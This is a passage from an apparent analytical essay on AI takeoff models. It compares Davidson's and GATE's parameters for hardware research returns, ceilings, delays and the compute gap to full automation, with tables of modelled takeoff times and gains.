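| 0.4 | 5.2 | 11 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 0.14 | 5.2 | 32 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.14 | 1.82 | 58 | 17 | 24 |

With λ = 1, the ceiling rules out infinite growth but delays a 300-fold gain by only about half a year. Chips improve through most of the range so quickly that the ceiling's slowing effect adds little time.

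Under GATE's published values, which include a low λ, each improvement in chips raises research effort, but the ceiling slows progress by more than the extra effort speeds it up. The growth rate of H falls from the first day, even with AI doing all the research and r above 1. If r is 5.2 instead, the growth rate rises for a while but peaks at about 4% above its starting level. The self-acceleration threshold is therefore of little use for forecasting when λ is this low.

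Predicted takeoff speed depends more on r when equipment is scarce. If laboratory equipment has a weight of 0.3 in chip research, as in Davidson's simpler equation, and its quantity stays fixed, research input rises only with H^0.7, and λ − φ in the formula becomes 0.7λ − φ. With λ = 1 and an r of 5.2, the time until H becomes infinite lengthens from 4.5 years to 7.2. Davidson's range of r now gives 6.5 to 7.8 years, a wider spread than before. GATE's values give about 170 years instead of 58, because an r of 1.82 is not far above the higher threshold of 1.43.

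Delays slow the fastest cases most. Any fixed delay rules out infinite growth, as the reviewer of Davidson's report also pointed out. If research effort depends on chips designed a year earlier, to allow for fabrication and installation, a 300-fold gain with λ = 1 and an r of 5.2 takes about 6.3 years instead of 4.5. With GATE's values, the same delay adds only a couple of months to 17 years, because chips improve so slowly that last year's are nearly as good as this year's.

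Ceilings, equipment and delays all slow progress, but λ remains the more important parameter as long as r stays well above the threshold. In this example, a delay adds nearly two years to the high-λ case and almost nothing to the low-λ case. This narrows the gap between them, but the high-λ case is still more than ten years faster.

### How far away full automation is

How much hardware returns matter also depends on how much more computation AI needs. Davidson's best guess and GATE's default are both that training AI that can do all tasks would take about 10^36 FLOP with early-2020s algorithms. Davidson compared this with a completed training run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The gap was more than eleven orders of magnitude, including the four that takeoff itself covers, so hardware would have many years to contribute.

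If the training run required is not much larger than today's, developers can get much of the extra compute by spending more. In 2023, Davidson estimated that the share of the world's computation going to the largest training run could rise by three to four orders of magnitude, but that only one or two would remain by 2030. After a wake-up, Davidson expected this share to triple every year, which adds about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Chips improving at 27.5% a year add 0.12. If takeoff starts while the share can still rise a lot, chip progress contributes little, whatever the value of r.

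The less additional compute full automation requires, the smaller the gap can be. If AI that can do everything needs only three orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest run so far, and today's AI can't yet do 20% of tasks, then the gap between 20% and 100% must be less than three orders of magnitude. Davidson's main simulations apply a similar check, discarding any combination of parameters in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

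A smaller gap shortens takeoff, which gives chip research less time to respond. Repeating case 1, with its starting total of 20 years of spending, shows how quickly the effect of r shrinks or grows:

| Length of takeoff | Gain if r is 4.3 | Gain if r is 5.2 | Gain if r is 7.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 5 years | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.40 |
| 15 years | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

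*Gain in FLOP per dollar from human research alone, in orders of magnitude, without a ceiling.*

A takeoff of 15 years is close to the 15.7 years in Davidson's long-timeline scenario. Over that period, uncertainty about r makes the hardware gain uncertain by almost two orders of magnitude. A ceiling would reduce the difference, since a gain of 4.6 orders of magnitude would bring chips close to GATE's limit. Even so, hardware returns would be one of the main influences on a takeoff this slow.

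Since 2023, AI research seems to have followed one of the faster paths in that year's simulations, and takeoff tends to be short on those paths. In the main simulations, the median date by which AI could readily automate 20% of hardware and software research was late 2036, and only a tenth of the runs reached that point before late 2026. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026 with only general human oversight. The two measures differ because Anthropic's covers a single software company and no chip research.

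λ also matters much less in a takeoff of a year or two. After a tenfold rise in chip research, chip designs would improve within a year by almost a full order of magnitude if λ is 1, and by 0.16 orders of magnitude if λ is 0.14. But most of the chips in use during that year would still have designs from before the increase.
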